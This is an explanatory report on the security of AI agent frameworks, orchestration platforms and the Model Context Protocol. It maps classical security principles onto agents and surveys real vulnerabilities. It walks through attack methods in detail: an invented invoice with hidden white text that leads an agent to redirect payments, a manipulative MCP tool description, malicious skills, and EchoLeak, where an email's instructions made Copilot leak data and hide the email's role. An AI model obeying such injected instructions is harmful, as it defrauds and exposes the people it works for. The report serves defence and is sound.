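# Agent Frameworks and Orchestration Platforms as an Attack Surface: Where the Categories of Classical Cybersecurity Hold and Where They Fail

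## What is agent orchestration, and what does classical security assume about software?

Agent orchestration is the coordination of AI agents, and of the tools and data they use, to complete a task. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, has other software carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies use these systems to triage support tickets, repair servers and process invoices, so they hold credentials, read mail and change records.

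The people who must secure agents already have categories such as authentication, least privilege and audit, which engineers developed for other kinds of software. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, security agencies from five countries advise organisations to treat agents as IT systems and manage them within existing security frameworks. They also warn that governance mechanisms made for human actors do not always translate to agents. Both points can be true, because whether a given category applies to agents depends on how agents work and on what the category assumes.

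### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary code around the model turns some of that text into actions, in a cycle:

1. A person or another program gives the agent a goal. The surrounding code places the goal in the model's context (the text the model reads before it answers), along with the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is a function or outside service that an agent can call, such as sending an email or querying a database.
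2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
3. The surrounding code runs the call, with whatever credentials that tool needs.
4. The code adds the result to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and chooses again, until it judges the goal met or the code reaches a limit on steps or cost.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for securing agents that manage server clusters, identifies the features of this loop that matter for security. Tool results re-enter the context, so anything one tool returns can influence which tool the model calls next. The model chooses the tool and its arguments only at run time. Many agents also keep memory between sessions, so a sentence from Monday's task can still affect what the agent does on Friday. The loop also helps the defender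 in one way, because the model never touches a payment system directly. Its output must first pass through step 3, where ordinary code can refuse the call.

Some systems that contain language models do not work this way. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, whose definitions Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*, use "workflow" for systems that link several models in predefined patterns, and "agent" for systems in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The distinction matters for security because a developer can list every possible order of steps in a workflow before it runs, but generally cannot do so for an agent.

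### Frameworks, platforms and the Model Context Protocol

An agent framework is a software library for building agents. It supplies a ready-made loop, a way to register tools, a message format, and ways to save state and pass work between agents. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-source frameworks, and the table summarizes the comparison. The sandbox mentioned in the last row is a closed-off environment for running code.

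| | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved state | Messages; persistence optional | State of a graph of steps, with checkpoints | State of agents and teams | Persistent workspaces and sessions |
| Names for agents | Roles that the application defines | Nodes and thread IDs | Agent IDs | Agent and session IDs |
| Place for permission checks | Application or middleware code | Routing rules, tool access, pauses for approval | Tools and approvals for each agent | Layered tool policies |
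| Code execution | Depends on the runtime; no mandatory sandbox | Depends on the runtime | Local or in a container | Configurable sandbox |

Lazer and colleagues caution readers of this comparison that an agent's name or session ID does not prove that a message came from that agent. They also caution that a framework that supports tool restrictions or approvals enforces them only after a developer configures them.

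An orchestration platform is a service that hosts agents. OpenClaw, with its gateway and persistent sessions, comes close to this description. A framework is code that a developer builds into a program, whereas a platform runs continuously and stores credentials for mail, databases and payment services, along with the state of unfinished tasks. It also starts agents on a schedule or in response to an event, and routes requests among agents and tools. An orchestrator, which can run inside a platform or an application built on a framework, splits a task and assigns the parts to agents and tools. Tina Schuchman, who heads engineering for Microsoft's agent platform Foundry, describes it as bringing tools together behind one endpoint "while centralizing governance, identity, and observability". Central control gives a defender one place to set rules, but it also puts many credentials behind one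 service, which makes a flaw there more damaging.

Agents and tools from different makers need a shared protocol to work together, and the most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By July 2026 its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol divides the work among hosts, servers and clients. A host is the application that contains the model, a server offers tools or data, and a client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.

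The client first asks a server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The host passes these to the model, which selects a tool. The client then sends the call, and the host adds the server's result to the model's context. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model selects them. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call.

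Since the July 2026 version of MCP, every request is self-contained and carries its own protocol version and client details. The tool's name is in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint that requests pass through) can route or refuse the call without opening the message body. This check is useful but coarse, because the header can show that a call goes to the tool for editing supplier records, while the new bank account number is normally in the body.

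Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most security duties to the host. The host holds the full conversation, gives each server only the part it needs, and prevents servers from seeing into one another. This resembles ordinary isolation between services, except that the host also gathers results from all of its clients, so text from servers that cannot see each other may end up side by side in the same model's context. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles of consent, privacy and tool safety, and they leave that work to whoever builds the application.

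### An invented example: paying the invoices

Dana works in a company's accounts department. She asks an orchestrator to settle the supplier invoices due this week. The orchestrator divides the job between two agents. A reader agent opens emails and attachments and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. A finance agent can make payments and edit supplier records. Both agents read and write a shared memory of supplier details, so they don't have to look up the same facts every week. They reach the mailbox, the payment service and the supplier database through MCP.

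Dana is the principal here, the person on whose authority the system acts. A program or an agent can also be a principal. Dana's request is an act of delegation, in which one principal gives another the authority to act for it, within limits. The orchestrator then delegates to the two agents. Dana never spelled out the limits, but if asked, she would readily say that the system should pay only what the company owes, and only to the suppliers it owes.

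One of the invoices contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank account, written in white on a white background where Dana can't see it. This is an attempt at prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its principal did not give. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call an injection indirect when the text is in outside content, such as an email or document, that the application later feeds to the model.

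The set-up resembles a scenario in the agencies' guidance in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only on the day of deployment.

### Seven trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Lazer and colleagues add that the receiving part has to judge for itself what authority the incoming material carries. They name seven such boundaries in agent systems, and Dana's request crosses all of them:

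- User to model: Dana's words enter the orchestrator's model.
- Outside content to model: emails and invoices, which strangers may have written, enter the reader agent's context.
- Model to tool: the finance agent's choice becomes a call to the payment service.
- Agent to files: the reader agent saves attachments in a folder and opens them again later.
- Agent to execution environment: the reader agent runs a short script to get the text out of a PDF, on a machine that may hold other things of value.
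- Agent to memory: both agents store supplier details and later rely on them. Memory poisoning is the planting of false or malicious content in state that an agent will later read as its own.
- Agent to agent: the reader agent hands its summary of each invoice to the finance agent.

When an agent calls a tool, opens a file or runs a script, conventional software receives the request, and a programmer can write an exact rule for that software to apply. But a model receives Dana's words, the text of the invoice and the other agent's summary, and no exact rule determines how the model will interpret them. Memory involves both, because a database can control who writes an entry but a model later interprets it.

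Lazer and colleagues ask of every boundary who makes the request, what that requester may do, and whether the origin of the request or data remains visible after it crosses. The last question concerns provenance, a record of where data or an instruction came from. If the reader agent writes "the supplier has new bank details" in its summary, the finance agent cannot tell whether that claim came from the supplier database or a stranger's PDF unless the system recorded its source.

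Practitioners have also developed taxonomies for comparing risks across systems. Threat taxonomies classify possible attacks and failures, while deployment taxonomies classify the systems themselves by properties such as autonomy, authority and exposure.

### The classical categories

Much of the vocabulary of computer security goes back to a tutorial from 1975 by Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their concern was the computer that many people share. In an airline's booking system, for instance, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while only the boarding agent may print the whole passenger list. They defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. The categories that enterprises use today are these:

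- Authentication verifies who is making a request. Dana enters a password and a code from her phone before the accounts system opens.
- Authorization settles what that principal may do. Dana may view invoices and may not view salaries.
- Roles and attributes are two ways of writing authorization rules. A role gives all accounts clerks the same rights. An attribute rule adds a condition, such as access on weekdays between nine and four, a case that Saltzer and Schroeder already mention.
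- Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its job needs. The account that restarts the printers can do nothing else.
- Complete mediation means checking every access at the time it happens. A door that reads a badge at each entry will stop an employee who lost her job at noon, and a door that somebody propped open in the morning will not.
- Separation of duties splits a sensitive act between people. One clerk enters a supplier's new bank account and a second clerk approves it.
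- Segmentation divides a network so that trouble in one part stays there. A visitor on the guest Wi-Fi cannot reach the payroll server.
- Audit keeps a record for later inspection. A log shows which account opened the salary file, and when.

Least privilege and complete mediation are two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. A third is separation of privilege (require two keys instead of one), which underlies separation of duties. The other five are economy of mechanism (keep the design small enough to inspect), fail-safe defaults (refuse access unless a rule permits it), open design (do not rely on attackers' ignorance), least common mechanism (let users share as little machinery as possible) and psychological acceptability (make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly). Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They doubted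 that records of a break-in could be relied on, because a clever attacker can undo the records along with the damage.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while complete mediation had not thrived. Complete mediation is demanding because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also said designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Podala Narasimha makes complete mediation the centre of his design for agents, in which every action passes through a channel that authenticates it, checks its arguments and logs it.

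Saltzer and Schroeder also described a form of protection they called "putting strings on information". One system, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program had read and labeled whatever the program wrote with the highest level it had read. This was an early case of information-flow control, which governs where data may travel and what it may influence, rather than who may open it. In 1975 few such systems existed, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

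### Four assumptions about software

A company that applies these categories to ordinary business software usually assumes that a program's code determines its behaviour. Reviewers read the code of a payment program, test it and then grant it access to the bank. As Podala Narasimha points out, an agent's behaviour depends on a model, a prompt and every piece of content that enters the context during a task, so a code review covers only part of what matters. Some classical protections don't need the assumption that code determines behaviour. The shared computers of 1975 had to contain programs that any user might write, and their hardware confined each program to its own stretch of memory whatever the program did. Such barriers work just as well when the program is an agent, but problems arise with the access that a company deliberately grants it.

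Engineers also assume that instructions are separate from data. A payment program treats the text of an invoice as characters to store or print, so a sentence in the invoice cannot redirect the program. Ordinary software sometimes breaks this rule, usually because of a bug that a programmer can find and fix. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and does not reliably tell them apart. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry guide, lists the failure to distinguish input from instructions as a separate threat category from the familiar failure to validate input.

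Least privilege also requires someone to know in advance what a component will need. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, the least set of privileges "necessary to complete the job", assumes that the job is already defined. Dana's request doesn't specify which emails matter, which attachments need a script or which records to check. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) write in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP replaces fixed, developer-controlled connections with more dynamic, user-driven ones. Even the list of tools that a server offers may change over time. Saltzer and Schroeder called changes to permissions during use a severe complication, and agents make such changes routine.

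Finally, the categories assume that an authenticated request expresses its principal's intent. If a payment request comes from Dana's account, the bank assumes that Dana wants the payment made. This assumption fails mainly when someone steals her password or tricks her. A related failure in programs has an older name, the confused deputy. In this failure, someone induces a program to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, though they lack that authority themselves. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker sends carefully worded requests to a trusted agent, which then does things that the attacker's own account could not.

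Network defences give little help here because a firewall cannot inspect the "semantic intent" of an MCP message (*Systematization of Knowledge*, 2025). If the finance agent sends a request to change a supplier's bank account, the database can verify that the agent sent it and may edit supplier records, but these checks don't establish whether Dana wanted the change.

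## How much of the risk is ordinary software insecurity?

An attacker who wants to redirect a supplier's payments can break into the server that runs the finance agent and use its credentials, without having to trick a model. Agent frameworks and orchestration platforms are ordinary programs with login pages, file parsers and web endpoints (addresses that accept requests from other computers), and they have the same kinds of bugs as other software.

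### Documented flaws in agent software

Security engineers describe such bugs with a few public schemes. A CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies a single flaw in a particular product. A CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies the kind of mistake, such as a missing login check. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

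Langflow, a tool for building and running agents, had a code-checking endpoint that would run any code sent to it, without requiring a login. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) classes this as missing authentication. Langflow's maintainers responded by requiring a login there. Daily Security Review's *Langflow RCE Flaw Actively Exploited* (2025) reports that Horizon3, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, warned that the fix added no true sandboxing or separation of privileges. Anyone who found another way to make Langflow run code would therefore have the same power over the server.

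A year later, the CVE Program's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) described another way to run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The endpoint had to work without a login because it served flows that users had made public. But it also accepted flows supplied by visitors and ran any code in them without a sandbox. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue five days after the record appeared.

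In August 2026 IBM disclosed three more code-execution flaws in Langflow, one of them in the public endpoint through which other agents can reach it (Security NEXT, *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性*, 2026). By 1 September hackers were exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-0768 (Arghire, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, 2026), and in October eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further exploitation attempts. Langflow is designed partly to run code that users write, so every new endpoint is a place where a developer can forget a check. Complete mediation would put the check where the code runs, whichever endpoint it came through.

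The flaw in langchain-core, the central package of LangChain, involves serialization, which turns a program's objects into text for storage or transport. LangChain marks its own objects with a special key. The CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) explains that the software did not neutralize the same key in data from users. When LangChain read that data back, it treated it as one of its own objects. Confusing data with instructions in this way is an old kind of bug that programmers can fix, and the maintainers fixed it. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) also connects the flaw with prompt injection. A model's output is also data, so text hidden in a document could trigger the bug by leading the model to produce the key.

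LangGraph had the same class of flaw in its checkpoints, the saved states from which an agent resumes its work. *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes how loading a malicious checkpoint could run code. A related flaw requires an attacker who can already write to the checkpoint database, and OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* lists no public patch for it. Until there is one, a company has to protect that database as carefully as its code.

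In n8n, a workflow automation platform, some workflows that began with a web form let anyone read files on the server without logging in. The CVE Program's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026) attributes this to improper input validation. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* lists it as one of five n8n flaws. Version 1.121.0 fixes it, but two of the others affect every version before 2.0.0, so a company that upgrades only far enough to fix the most severe flaw is still exposed to those two.

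OpenClaw's control page took its gateway's address from a link without checking it and automatically sent its access token to that address. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an attacker who received the token could change the sandbox settings and tool policies that defenders use to restrain the agent, and then run commands. Limiting the gateway to connections from its own machine did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

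| Product and CVE number | Flaw class | CVSS severity | Evidence of exploitation | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication | 9.8 | In CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection, missing authentication | 9.3 | In CISA's catalogue since 25 March 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| langchain-core, CVE-2025-68664 | Unsafe deserialization | 9.3 | Proof of concept only (December 2025) | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
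| LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint, CVE-2025-64439 | Unsafe deserialization | High | Not stated | 3.0 |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | Improper input validation | 10.0 | None noted by CISA on 8 January 2026 | 1.121.0 |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | Exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere | 8.8 | Not in CISA's catalogue in spring 2026 | 2026.1.29 |

The entry on exploitation of OpenClaw comes from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). The scores use two versions of CVSS, so small differences between them mean little. Severity is also a poor guide to which flaws attackers exploit. The n8n flaw has the highest possible score, but CISA had seen no exploitation of it the day after publication. Attackers were using both of the Langflow flaws in the table.

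### What the counts can and cannot measure

These cases could be unusual, so it helps to look at larger collections. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) analysed 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language-model components. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22). The study found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models.

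They then classified a random sample of 100 advisories using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guides. The largest groups were supply chain (44%), excessive agency (20%), which means too much autonomy or permission, and prompt injection (18%), and 37% of the advisories belonged to more than one group. One advisory covers a flaw in the spacy-llm package that is correctly labeled code injection, but an attacker reaches it through prompt templates and model-generated text. A programmer can learn from the label what to repair, but not how the model is involved in the attack. Shifat and colleagues conclude that advisories capture defects in code but underrepresent exposure that runs through a model.

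Advisories also don't cover every attack, because maintainers usually publish one when they have found a defect that a new version can correct. If the reader agent obeys the white text in Dana's invoice, there may be no such defect, and so no advisory. The study is therefore good evidence that the coding mistakes in agent software are familiar ones, but it doesn't show how much of the total harm to agent systems comes from coding mistakes.

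*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds that most flaws in language-model software are conventional. But the flaws that involve a model differ significantly in type from the rest, and on average they include 28.8% more critical cases than other flaws in language-model software and 35.1% more than flaws in conventional software. A company that prioritizes by number of advisories would give these flaws too little attention.

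Raw advisory counts can be a poor measure of how insecure a framework is, as OpenClaw shows. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by 15 May. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, reports more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs from public trackers over five months, and notes that other sources reached larger totals with different counting rules. The pace of advisories also reflects how closely people were examining the software. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and the flow increased as more researchers joined.

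The gateway accounts for 121 of the 470, the channels that bring in messages for 119, and the component that decides which commands may run for 77. The last group rests on the mistaken assumption that software can tell what a command will do by analysing its text. Engineers who filter web input by looking for forbidden patterns have had the same problem for decades.

*ASTELD* also reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw instances were reachable from the internet, and that more than 15,000 of them were open to attack through known code-execution flaws. These numbers are rough and come from outside reports. If they are even close, thousands of owners had given strangers a way into a program that can run commands on their machines. The remedy is to install updates and close ports.

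### Why the same bug costs more on a platform

An attacker who can run code on the server that hosts Dana's agents gets a foothold in the network, as he would on a server that hosts only a photo gallery, but instead of photos he gets credentials for the mailbox, the payment service and the supplier database. The platform can't drop these credentials because the agents need them to do their work. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25052* (2026) describes how an n8n user with permission to edit workflows could read files on the host, find credentials there and take over every other user's account, including their automations.

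The largest example involves a product with an AI chat agent, although the thieves did not need the AI. Salesloft Drift is a chat agent for sales teams that customers connect to Salesforce, where they keep their client records. The connection uses OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act on an account in another without the password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to at least 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud.

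Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, explained that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. A company could therefore be exposed without making a mistake in its own Salesforce settings. Salesforce received valid tokens from an application that its customers had approved, and its core platform had no flaw.

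The controls that limited the damage were all old ones:

- Revocation ended the attacks. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token on 20 August.
- Narrow scope protected most mailboxes. The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email integration, but could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.
- Audit logs survived. The attacker deleted records of the query jobs, but the logs remained intact for investigators.

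The advice for agent platforms is equally familiar. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own keys and replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. If Dana's platform followed this advice, a thief who broke in on Sunday might find no usable key to the payment service, because the finance agent works only on weekdays. Short-lived credentials would not remove the danger entirely, since a thief who broke in during a payment run would still find a usable key.

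### Skills, tools and MCP servers from other people

Agents also depend on parts that strangers write. OpenClaw users can give their agent new abilities by installing packages called "skills" from a community site, ClawHub. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026), an article for IBM, describes a campaign in early 2026 in which attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills. Many posed as productivity, cryptocurrency or coding tools, and once a user installed one, it could put information-stealing software on the machine. Several were among the most downloaded packages on the site, so a high download count did not show that a skill was safe.

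Public code libraries have had this problem for years. Shifat and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found thousands of malicious packages in Python's public registry. The packages relied on misleading names and similar tricks. The five countries' agencies warn of the same practice, which they call squatting, with tools and agents. They add that an agent or tool may load new packages while it runs, bringing in code that nobody has reviewed.

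Two standard defences, digital signatures and software bills of materials, help here. A digital signature lets a computer verify that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, so a company can reject an MCP server that someone modified on its way from the publisher. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components inside a product, which lets the company find every program that contains the vulnerable version of langchain-core within minutes of the announcement. The agencies recommend such inventories, along with a registry of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions. All of these measures work for agents as they do for other software, though a malicious skill can still have a valid signature.

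A tool's description is harder to check. Suppose Dana's company adds an MCP server that converts currencies. The server sends the finance agent's model a description claiming that the company requires this tool for every payment and that the tool needs the supplier's full bank details. Nobody has altered the package, so its signature is valid, and the inventory lists the right version. A malware scanner finds nothing, because the code does convert currencies and only receives what the agent sends it. The harmful part is the English text of the description, which conventional software treats as documentation but the model uses to decide what to do.

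The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format without persuasive language. A host can also store the description that a reviewer approved and refuse the tool if the text later changes. This ordinary integrity check would stop a server that swaps in a malicious description after approval, but it can't determine whether the original wording was safe. A reviewer has to judge how a model will respond to that wording, and no exact test exists for that.

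A reviewer can at least read a tool's description before anyone uses the tool, but its results differ on every call and enter the same context. The agencies advise companies to validate the results too, but validating free text means guessing how a model will interpret it.

### The case for using existing frameworks

The agencies give several reasons in their May 2026 guidance for managing agents within existing security frameworks. Agents run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face the same threats as other such systems. As companies build AI into more of their processes, AI risks become harder to distinguish from other risks, and it would be hard to decide what a separate discipline should cover. Existing frameworks contain tested practices, such as layered defences, identity management, monitoring and incident response. The agencies think these practices matter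 more for agents than for other software, because autonomy can amplify a conventional weakness.

Ristig and Hill take nearly the opposite view, calling agent flaws a new class of security problem and arguing that the CVE system suits discrete, well-defined defects, not programs that act on their own. As evidence, they note that OpenClaw flaws were disclosed faster than CVE numbers were assigned. Most patch-management tools rely on those numbers, so a flaw without one may never appear on a company's dashboard. This is a serious practical problem, but it mainly shows that an existing process lacks capacity. Their leading example also fits the agencies' position better than their own. They present ClawJacked as indirect prompt injection, but by their description the flaw let malicious websites break into OpenClaw by repeated guessing (brute force). Limiting login attempts is a standard defence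 against that.

The agencies' argument fully explains the flaws in Langflow, LangGraph, n8n and OpenClaw's control page, and the Salesloft Drift theft. In each case, an engineer with no knowledge of language models could name the control that failed and propose a fix that would work whatever the model did. Companies with good frameworks can still have such flaws. Langflow's maintainers closed one endpoint in 2025 and had to close another in 2026, although a principle from 1975 covers both.

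Ordinary software insecurity explains the langchain-core flaw itself, which is a bug that the published fix removes. Existing practice is less helpful for anticipating how an attacker might reach such a bug, because a developer who carefully checks user input may not think to distrust the model's output. In the ClawHub campaign, ordinary insecurity explains the malware, which would be just as harmful in any other package, but not the misleading tool description. The agencies' remedy for that description is a rule about writing style, which no existing framework would have contained.

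The agencies concede part of this. They write that analysing components one at a time is insufficient, because risks often emerge from interactions between parts that are not themselves flawed, and that current threat frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents. Dana's invoice is an example. Even if her company patched every product in the table, verified every signature and issued keys that expire within an hour, the reader agent would still open the invoice and pass its hidden text to a model.

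## How can an agent with valid permissions do what nobody authorized?

Suppose the hidden text in Dana's invoice works. No attacker has broken into anything, and every system along the way makes the checks its designers intended:

1. Dana logs in with her password and the code from her phone, so the orchestrator has a genuine request from an authenticated employee.
2. The mail server accepts the reader agent's token, which permits it to open invoices. The attachment contains no malware, so the virus scanner lets it through.
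3. A script extracts the text from the PDF. Colour disappears in this step, and the white sentence reaches the model as ordinary characters next to the amount and the due date.
4. The reader agent writes in its summary that the supplier has a new bank account, and sends the summary to the finance agent, as it does every week.
5. The finance agent calls the tool for editing supplier records. Its token is current and its role includes edits. The database checks both at the moment of the call, as complete mediation requires, and changes the account.
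6. The finance agent pays the invoice. The payment service receives a valid order for the correct amount, payable to the account on file.

Least privilege doesn't help, because suppliers sometimes change banks and the finance agent needs permission to record the change. Separation of duties could have helped, because a clerk who phoned the supplier before approving the new account would have discovered the fraud. Dana's company has divided the work between two agents, but the finance agent relies on the reader agent's summary and checks nothing independently.

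A model's safety training is unlikely to help either. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. Changing a supplier's bank account is everyday clerical work, so safety training gives a model no reason to refuse it.

They also add agency control to the traditional goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Agency control means that a model cannot exceed its tool privileges, the organisation's policy or the user's intent. Access control enforces privileges and any policy that someone has written down as rules, but it doesn't cover intent.

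### Hardy's compiler

Long before language models, security engineers knew of programs that misused valid permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

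The company's billing records were in the same system directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argued that the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It needed its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission, not on whose behalf it was writing. Hardy pointed out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission.

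Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but no list of forbidden names would stay complete, and some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write to it.

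Like the compiler, the finance agent uses its own authority for someone who has none. But the person who named the billing file controlled only where the compiler wrote its output. The compiler still compiled a program and wrote debugging information, as its code prescribed. The author of the hidden text can influence which action the agent takes, as well as its details.

This weakens Hardy's remedy. A programmer can attach the user's capability to the debugging output because a particular line of code writes that output. An agent has no such line because the model selects which tool to use, and for what purpose, at run time. If the agent holds a capability for editing supplier records, the hidden text can cause it to use that capability. Capabilities still limit the damage to what they permit, and they would protect Dana's supplier completely if the finance agent had none for changing bank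 accounts during a payment run.

### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases that engineers have understood for almost 30 years. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a language for giving commands to databases, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and have the database run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

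David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 because he had noticed that experienced web security specialists often assumed the two problems were alike. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. According to David C, language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. Developers can mark a passage as data or train a model to give it less weight, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

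David C therefore recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare's engineers tried to do, but they can only reduce how often a model gets confused and how much harm results. He advises them to assume that an attacker who controls what the model reads has direct access to its tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. Filters that block known phrases are a poor defence because an attacker can reword the text. A language model may be the wrong technology for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

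He claims only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. A well-trained model might still resist nearly all attacks, but good test results don't guarantee this, because they cover only the attacks that someone has tried. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection for every possible input, including those nobody has thought of.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files, shows how this works in a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal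 documents. Following the instructions, Copilot wrote an answer that made the employee's software send confidential details to an outside server without the employee clicking anything.

The attack could expose any email or file that Copilot was able to read for that employee. The outsider never logged in, and Copilot stayed within the employee's permissions. Reddy and Gujral match the steps to categories in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53:

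| Control category | Why the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| Input validation and spam protection | The email read like a request to a colleague, and Microsoft's injection filter missed it |
| Least privilege | Copilot could read outside emails and internal files, and put both in the same context |
| Information-flow enforcement and boundary protection | The output filter missed the link, and the data left through a Microsoft service on the list of approved addresses |
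| Audit | The instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no sign of outside influence |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and customers did not have to do anything. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real victim. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. These options restore a boundary between outsiders' text and internal files, but when they are on, Copilot may miss an email the employee needs.

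EchoLeak depended partly on conventional mistakes that a programmer can fix. An output filter missed one way of writing a link, and an approved service passed requests on to third parties. Fixing these flaws blocks this attack, but the model may still follow instructions in another email.

Public records describe the flaw in terms that suggest a conventional repair. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists it as injection, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as command injection, the class for programs that pass unfiltered text to an operating system. David C warns against this analogy. The flaw's severity is also open to interpretation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

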